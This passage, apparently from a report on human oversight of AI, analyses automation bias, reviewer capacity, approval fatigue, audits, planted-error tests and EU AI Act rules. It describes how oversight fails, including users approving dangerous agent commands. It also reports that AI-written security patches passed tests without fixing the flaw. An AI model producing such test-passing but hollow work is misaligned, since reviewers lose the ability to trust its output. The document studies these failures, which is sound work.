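The researchers also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. They concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge that the model lacked. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the result gives no evidence that questioning the model further exposed its errors.

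A simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they can and accept the model's answers to the rest, would explain much of the benefit. This works until the model can correctly answer every question the person can. Reviewers who lose skills through long reliance on AI would reach that point sooner.

Doctors have far more relevant knowledge than online volunteers, but wrong advice affects them too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

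| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The confidence interval for the drop in reasoning scores ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the errors clearly did harm despite the training.

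Only half of the cases contained errors, so the averages understate the effect of those errors. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). This is a rough estimate, since the cases with errors may have been harder or easier than the rest. It suggests that most wrong recommendations did not lead to a wrong diagnosis, but a large minority did.

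The trial had no group without AI, so it is unknown how many of these diagnoses the physicians would have got right alone. Some may have skimmed the case and copied the AI's answer. Others may have followed the AI over their own first thought, or had no better idea. Training in how to evaluate AI output would do little to help a physician who does not know the disease. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may still have prevented some errors.

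In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a way of showing physicians which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. There were again six cases, with errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and the average of accuracy ratings from three language models of different families.

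The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, although the true benefit could be small. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since physicians could not use the general accuracy figure to identify which three recommendations were wrong.

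The traffic light may work less well in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models that were trained on similar texts may share it, in which case the light will stay green.

Wrong recommendations are also rarer in practice than in the trial. Suppose the light comes on for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of the warnings are justified, but if only 5% are wrong, 30% of the warnings are justified. Physicians who see many false warnings may start to ignore the light.

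### When people reject correct advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. To measure both tendencies, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

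The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and only 45% of those invited took part, so the cadets may have differed from the public for other reasons. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake.

Kahn and colleagues also give a real example of people rejecting a correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Radiologists have made a similar mistake. They gave an AI's predictions too little weight on average, and The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) notes that they often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

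These results are compatible with the Anthropic trial because the situations were different. The cadets had an answer of their own, and radiologists interpret X-rays for a living. Many of the analysts had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own, and they were new to farming. People probably defer more when they have no answer to defend or doubt their knowledge of the subject.

The form of the advice probably matters too. A radiologist who disagrees with a probability can write down a different diagnosis, but the analysts were working with an agent that could give reasons and reply to objections, and rejecting its choice might have meant redoing part of the work. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, which made the judges less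 accurate.

A long run of correct outputs also encourages people to stop checking, while an early, visible mistake can discourage them from using the system at all. The available experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most. The same reviewer may approve routine cases with little checking yet resist good advice on cases they feel strongly about.

Measures that make experts accept fewer wrong outputs can also make them reject more correct ones, and vice versa. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital warns its doctors not to trust it. If the warning leads them to catch ten more of the 100 errors but also to reject another 2% of the 900 correct outputs, they remove ten errors and add 18. A cue that differs from case to case, like the traffic light, could avoid this if it is accurate enough, because a green light gives doctors a reason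 to accept an answer they would otherwise have overridden.

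## Limits on review as volume and difficulty grow

The physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's advice had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than twelve minutes each. Few organisations could spend that long reviewing every output of an AI system. Some outputs are too difficult for the available reviewers to assess, however much time they have. People who rely on AI may also get worse at judging its work.

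### Questions multiply faster than variables

An expert who considers every pair of variables in a causal graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 questions to answer. The eight variables of the Asia network make 28 pairs, 20 variables make 190, and 394 variables make 77,421. At one minute per pair, the 394-variable graph would take about 1,290 hours, or 32 forty-hour weeks.

A causal network with 394 variables does exist, and about 100 people built most of it in far less time. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*, recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The work had four steps:

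1. Participants proposed and ranked causes that might have surprising effects, such as poverty or ambition. The researchers kept the top eight.
2. Participants proposed about ten effects of each cause, and five people voted on each proposal. The winner became the next link in a chain, and the process continued until the chains had five terms on average.
3. A group of 96 participants edited the chains. Each saw a randomly chosen chain and could add, delete or reorder terms. The new version joined the old one in the pool.
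4. The researchers merged all 1,567 chains, drawing an arrow wherever one term came directly after another.

Editing a chain took 59 seconds per link, compared with 68 seconds to answer a question about a single link. But most of the time saved came from leaving pairs out. The finished network had 1,329 arrows, so fewer than 2% of the 77,421 pairs appeared side by side in a chain. With about four links per chain, the editing took very roughly 110 hours.

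A missing arrow in this network usually means that nobody thought of putting the two terms together, so it does not rule out a direct effect the way a missing arrow in an expert's causal graph would. Lin and colleagues note that people find it easier to list the links they know than to rule out all the others, but analysts then need further checks to tell rejected links from unexamined ones.

The network also contains loops, so it is not a causal graph in the strict sense. "Knowledge" leads to "discovery" in 64 chains, and "discovery" leads to "knowledge" in 57. The researchers also had no true network to compare it with. In an earlier experiment, they asked about single pairs and sought 50 answers for each. Most participants saw a causal link in 80% of the established cause-effect pairs, but also in 40% of the pairs made by shuffling the same terms. Some shuffled pairs may really be related,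 but people probably also see causes that are not there. Asking 50 people about every pair of 394 variables would take 3.9 million answers and would not remove these shared errors.

An expert could instead put the variables in order, with causes before their effects. If A comes before B and B comes before C, a sorting program can infer that A comes before C without asking the expert. The table shows the maximum number of questions that merge sort, a standard sorting method, could need.

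| Variables | Questions about every pair | Questions to sort them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 20 | 190 | 69 |
| 394 | 77,421 | 3,035 |

At a minute per comparison, sorting 394 variables would take about 51 hours, instead of 1,290 for comparing every pair. But sorting assumes that the expert has a single consistent order in mind, and causes do not always provide one. In the Asia network, smoking affects bronchitis, while a visit to Asia is unrelated to both. An expert forced to choose might put bronchitis before the visit and the visit before smoking. The program would then wrongly infer that bronchitis comes before smoking, without having the expert compare the two. Asking which event happened first would avoid this problem if the expert knows the dates.

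Sorting also skips the questions that could expose a contradiction, so analysts have to ask a few of them anyway, which reduces the saving. Even a correct order rules out only one direction for each of the 77,421 links and doesn't eliminate any link entirely.

Expert answers can also reduce the number of statistical tests, but a program that uses them carelessly can make mistakes even when the expert is right. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, found this problem in several widely used programs. When an expert says that two variables have no direct link, these programs delete the link without testing it. But the test would also have shown which other variables make the two independent, and the PC algorithm needs this information to find colliders. Without it, the algorithm can point other arrows the wrong way. The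 researchers instead postpone these tests until the algorithm has deleted other links and has fewer combinations to try.

### When there are not enough reviewers

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day with AI and wants a person to spend three minutes reviewing each. That is 500 hours of work a day, which would take about 63 people working eight hours without a break. If it employs only ten reviewers, they can spend about 29 seconds on each decision.

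Checking the system itself takes additional staff time. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford needed 115 hours of work over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need nearly 2,900 hours for one round of audits.

Human review can be very brief when a company does not pay for more time. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours, the work of about 45 full-time doctors for two months.

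The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which is much simpler than a modern AI model. It compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company will cover it. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna's savings depended on keeping reviews short. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which is more than Cigna expected to save on each one.

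Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care, because reviews take place after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company later told a court that the lawsuits over PxDx rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process.

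The reported figures do not show how many denials were wrong. Few mistakes would have come to light, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that his doctor had ordered and that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

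Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that the PxDx algorithm met this condition because doctors used it. The judge disagreed that the plans' wording allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

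At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the judge had not found that Cigna did this. The judge also dismissed the PxDx claims of three plaintiffs after Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the system for them. In its reply to the remaining claims, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027.

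### Requests from coding agents

People who use AI coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of small approval decisions a day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove users were careless.

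A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

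An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. The company does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so false override rates can't be compared. Still, humans caught so few of the commands that the requests gave little protection.

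Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, perhaps because a plan is a larger decision than a single command and comes up less often, though some may have wanted something different. But many had stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

### More software flaws than people can fix

In software security, AI can find possible flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software makers access to its strongest models. The project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

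| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Listed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count of 629 repaired flaws, out of 5,087 it had disclosed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to the report. The count of 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the register. Even by the higher count, about 88% of the disclosed flaws had no known repair.

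The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the register between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. Anthropic updates the register in occasional batches, so the true number of recent repairs may be higher.

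Much of the delay comes before anyone starts a repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. According to KIberblick, outside firms had checked 6,376 by November, leaving about 31,600 unchecked. At an hour each, those would take one full-time person nearly 18 years.

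Anthropic has sent almost 5,000 unchecked vulnerability reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck counts 34 that curl has published. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment.

The outside firms, by contrast, judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid. Unchecked reports may therefore be much less reliable, but curl is only one project. The standards behind the two figures also differ, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers choose not to fix it.

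KIberblick runs a much smaller search for flaws and checks each flaw it finds before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but the checking limits how many it can report. In May, Anthropic had already said that the human capacity to sort, report and repair flaws was the bottleneck. AI could also write the repairs, but someone would have to check which ones work.

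### Outputs that reviewers cannot judge

It can be very difficult to tell whether an AI has repaired a software flaw correctly. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Some repairs passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and others subtly changed how the program behaved.

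The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and chose difficult flaws, so the models would probably do better on routine ones. But a reviewer could easily miss failures like these, because someone who does not know the other ways to exploit a flaw sees a change that looks sensible and a list of passed tests.

Extra time may not help such a reviewer much. In the formula catch rate = L × K × H, more time mainly raises L, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer examines properly. If the reviewer knows enough to recognise only 10% of the errors, K is 10% and the catch rate cannot exceed 10%. Studying the program can raise K, but that may take months.

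Mathematicians reached this limit before AI wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of its calculations. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step. The team finished in 2014.

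Such a proof uses a formal language, like Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps, regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. The reader can skip the proof but still has to check that the theorem and its definitions express the intended claim. They should also check that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

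Suppose a company asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so the proof would be correct even though the program is useless. The company also needs a proof that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. A reviewer can spot this missing requirement by reading a two-line specification, without reading any of the program.

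The mistake can be harder to find in research. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote the proof in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers that stated the problem. Aristotle had proved the version without that condition, which is easier because it follows from a known result. Lean could not have detected the omission, because the easier version is also a true theorem.

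Similarly, a proof that a repaired program never reads the wrong part of memory would not show that the program still does everything its users need. For many decisions, there is no precise statement to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of "medically necessary" that would settle whether Cigna should pay for a blood test.

Sometimes a simpler check is enough. KIberblick advises maintainers to ask for a reproducible demonstration of each reported flaw. They can then run the demonstration instead of working out from the code whether an attack is possible, though they still have to decide how much harm the flaw could do. A demonstration makes a true report easier to confirm, but a repair is harder to check because it has to stop attacks that nobody has demonstrated.

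### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers may also become less able to recognise errors if AI does the work they used to practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

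| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to rely on the AI's highlights and searched less carefully without them.

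But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Detection with AI was also lower than it had been before the centres introduced AI. That could mean the doctors' own searching had got worse, or that the patients or working conditions were different. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of centres without AI. A stronger replication would randomly choose when each centre starts using AI, keep workloads similar and follow the doctors for longer than three months.

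If the effect is real, it could weaken review. If a reviewer's K fell by a fifth, from 70% to 56%, while L stayed at 80% and H at 75%, the catch rate would drop from 42% to about 34%, even though the reviewer was just as conscientious.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent can take over a whole task, including the small decisions through which people learn how the work can go wrong. A programmer who no longer writes code gets less practice at finding faults in it, and a beginner may never learn the skill. As agents improve, people hand over more work and so may be least prepared when an agent makes a serious mistake.

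The strongest objection is that checking work and doing it are different skills. A person may be able to check the statement of a theorem without being able to prove it, or run a demonstration of an attack they couldn't have invented. If people use the time that agents save to practise these checks, oversight could improve even as their old skills fade. The colonoscopy study doesn't settle this, because it measured how well doctors found adenomas on their own, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes.

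The objection is most convincing when a reviewer can rely on something besides their own judgement, such as a proof checker or a working attack. Even then, someone has to know what to check. A reviewer had to understand the problem to notice that Erdős had left out a condition, and mathematicians gain that understanding largely by trying to prove things themselves. In a colonoscopy, if both the AI and the doctor miss an adenoma, the doctor gets no signal during the examination to look again.

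## Directing and testing expert review

When an AI system produces more outputs than experts can check, someone has to decide which ones the experts see. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day, ten reviewers who spent three minutes on each case could check 1,600. Their employer also needs to measure how many errors they catch, because a signature on each case does not show that.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

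A deferral rule determines, case by case, whether to use the AI's answer or have a person decide instead. A simple version sends the case to a person when

person's expected loss + cost of asking < AI's expected loss

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a hospital puts the harm of a misread scan at $1,000 and the cost of a specialist's time at $20 per scan.

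| Scan | AI's chance of error | AI's expected loss | Specialist's chance of error | Specialist's expected loss plus $20 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1% | $10 | 2% | $40 | AI |
| Blurred image | 30% | $300 | 10% | $120 | Specialist |
| Disease too early to show | 40% | $400 | 39% | $410 | AI |

Asking the specialist about the blurred scan saves $180 on average. The AI is least reliable on the third scan, but the specialist is hardly more reliable, so the hospital would benefit more from ordering a different kind of test.

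A rule based only on the AI's reliability would miss that distinction. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, suggests accepting an output when the AI will clearly succeed, rejecting it when the AI will probably fail, and sending borderline cases to people. This rule is easier to apply because the hospital does not need to know how accurate its specialists are on each kind of scan. But it could fill the specialists' day with cases they cannot resolve, and someone still has to decide the cases where the hospital rejects the AI's output.

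If more cases meet the rule than the reviewers can handle, they should start with the ones that have the largest expected saving, reviewing a scan that would save $180 before one that would save $15.

### When the rule sends the wrong cases

The rule depends on an estimate of the AI's chance of error, and that estimate can be wrong. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's error rate on its clear images is 30% instead of 1%, the rule still leaves those scans to the AI, at an actual expected loss of $300 each. Even with a specialist who was wrong 10% of the time, the expected cost would have been only $120. Since no person looks at these scans, the hospital may not notice the errors for a long time.

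The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have caused this problem, because it assigned a low risk with high confidence to patients the doctors were worried about. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes another algorithm, which detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. A second hospital that relied on the first one's error rates would have withheld cases that its radiologists needed to review.

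The estimate of the specialist's accuracy can also be wrong. Perhaps the specialist misread 10% of blurred scans in a study that allowed twelve minutes per scan, but misreads 30% in a busy clinic that allows two. The expected loss is then $320, and the hospital is paying $20 a scan for no improvement. The rule can cause this decline itself, because it takes away the easy scans and leaves the specialist with a full day of blurred ones. It would be safer to measure specialists' accuracy on the cases they will receive, at their normal pace.

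The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which an AI score determined which mammograms got a second reader, comes closest to a large test of deferral with real experts. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested a rule for adding a second expert, not one for leaving cases to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues considered leaving cases to the AI, but they calculated the benefit from readings of past X-rays. Neither study shows how well radiologists perform when they receive only the cases an AI cannot handle.

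Developers are nevertheless designing such systems. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* is a legal case study of software that rules out prostate cancer on some MRI scans by itself and sends uncertain ones for manual review. Users must also be able to send any case to a radiologist, for example if the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan. This lets staff catch errors in cases the software did not mark as uncertain, but only if someone looks at the scan.

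### Random audits

An organisation can look for confident errors by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of outputs, including those the AI was sure about. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 300 outputs contain no errors is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n clean cases is about 3/n, which gives about 10% for 30 cases and about 0.1% for 3,000. If the auditors find one error among 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

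An audit of this size would probably miss rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 would kill a patient, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a fatal one. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, auditors would need to check 30,000 outputs and find no fatal errors. Meanwhile, at that rate, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make about one fatal error daily.

Errors that affect a small group can also go undetected. If 5% of patients belong to a minority, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 cases only rules out an error rate above about 18% for that group. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) argues that human oversight often misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern. An audit could detect it, but only if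 it samples enough patients from each group.

Auditors also have to recognise errors. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 300 cases rules out an error rate above about 2%, not 1%. A larger sample doesn't help if they miss every error of a certain kind or use the wrong standard. For example, the algorithm that ranked patients for extra care would have passed an audit of its cost predictions despite its racial bias.

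The organisation should also make sure that its experts do the checking themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to grade them. An expert who does this could pass on the AI's mistakes as an independent finding.

### Planted errors

Audits of final decisions show how many errors remain, but not how many the reviewers removed. If 0.5% of approved outputs are wrong, the reviewers may have caught half of the errors made by a 99% accurate AI, or none of those made by a 99.5% accurate one. With the 99% accurate AI, auditors would have to check about 4,000 of its original outputs to find 40 errors and see how many of them the reviewers caught.

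Planting errors is quicker. A tester puts known wrong outputs into the reviewers' normal queue and counts how many they correct. If the reviewers correct 30 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. With 300 out of 400, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%. For a single reviewer who corrects 8 out of 10, the interval is about 49% to 94%, so a small test is a poor basis for comparing individuals.

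Airport security uses this method routinely. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Anthropic's study of coding agents was also a planted-error test, with a dangerous command put into each session.

The test should include outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose the reviewers wrongly change 6 of 200 correct outputs, a false override rate of 3%. If they catch 75% of errors and the AI is 95% accurate, review removes about 38 errors per 1,000 outputs and adds about 29. But the interval for the false override rate runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At the upper end, review would add about 61 errors, more than it removes, so the hospital would need a larger test before concluding that review helps.

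Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If three quarters of the planted errors are obvious, the measured catch rate is 75%. If three quarters of the AI's real errors are subtle, the true catch rate is 45%.

A tester can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes the AI has made. A breast-screening programme, for instance, could use mammograms the AI had cleared in women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. An insurer could use the AI's denials that were overturned on appeal. These examples are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only errors that someone discovered.

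Planting errors frequently may make reviewers more careful, because they have more reason to look closely if they know that one output in 20 is a test than if one in 100 is wrong. This helps while the testing continues, but the measured catch rate might not last if it stopped. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a test that planted errors only in the first few minutes would have overestimated their catch rate. The tester must also be able to withdraw a planted error that a reviewer approves before it affects a patient or customer.

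Planting errors in the auditors' sample would also make audits more informative. If auditors catch 75% of realistic planted errors and find no other errors in 300 cases, the audit rules out a true error rate above about 1.3%. If their real catch rate is 60%, the bottom of the 60% to 86% interval, the limit is about 1.7%.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and medicine. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

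- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which reduces the risk of anchoring. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

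These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in education or criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

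Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. A hospital's workload may lead doctors to trust an AI too much, for example, and the provider has little control over that workload. Another article of the Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider.

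Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled physicians despite their AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of this bias directly. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on it and hold both providers and users accountable.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. The first is a checklist, which an inspector can use to confirm that staff have been trained and that there is a stop button. The second is an experiment, in which researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it with reviewers who catch almost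 no bad outputs.

Experiments cost more than checklists and require expertise that small companies may lack. Their results may not carry over to another workplace, or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. A small planted-error test could be a practical compromise where people agree on what counts as an error. It would be harder to use for hiring, where two fair-minded managers may prefer different candidates.

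### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can protect bad systems. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. For example, a city might adopt an unreliable fraud detector because a caseworker has to confirm each accusation, then blame the caseworker for the mistakes.

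Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not let a provider use a reviewer in place of a sound system. Article 14 concerns risks that remain after the provider has met other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. People also catch some failures developers did not foresee, as the child-welfare workers did when they noticed wrong risk scores.

But a legal duty is a weak safeguard if nobody checks its effect. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could proceed only if its case won approval in a democratic public review. Publishing catch rates would help, since an agency could hardly present a reviewer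 who catches 5% of errors as a serious safeguard.

Others would keep the reviewer but improve the conditions of the job. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed the four conditions mentioned earlier: knowledge, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program explains that their framework covers a system from purchase to retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

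A hospital could test each condition. It could compare how often doctors catch the system's errors with and without a time limit, to see whether they lack time or knowledge. It could also run a drill to see whether doctors can stop the system, and ask what happened to colleagues who overrode it.

Formal authority to override an AI means little if experts have strong reasons not to use it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI has flagged it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care, but overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the AI turns out to be right. A test that plants errors in the AI's output but carries none of these consequences might overestimate how often doctors would override the AI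 in real life.

### Medical AI without a clinician's check

The legal scholar Nicholson Price doubts that the four conditions are realistic for much of medicine. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that doctors are poorly prepared for the burden of oversight. He added in an interview with Michigan Law that they are often unavailable. An AI that can do part of an eye specialist's job but needs a specialist to check every answer doesn't help patients who cannot see one.

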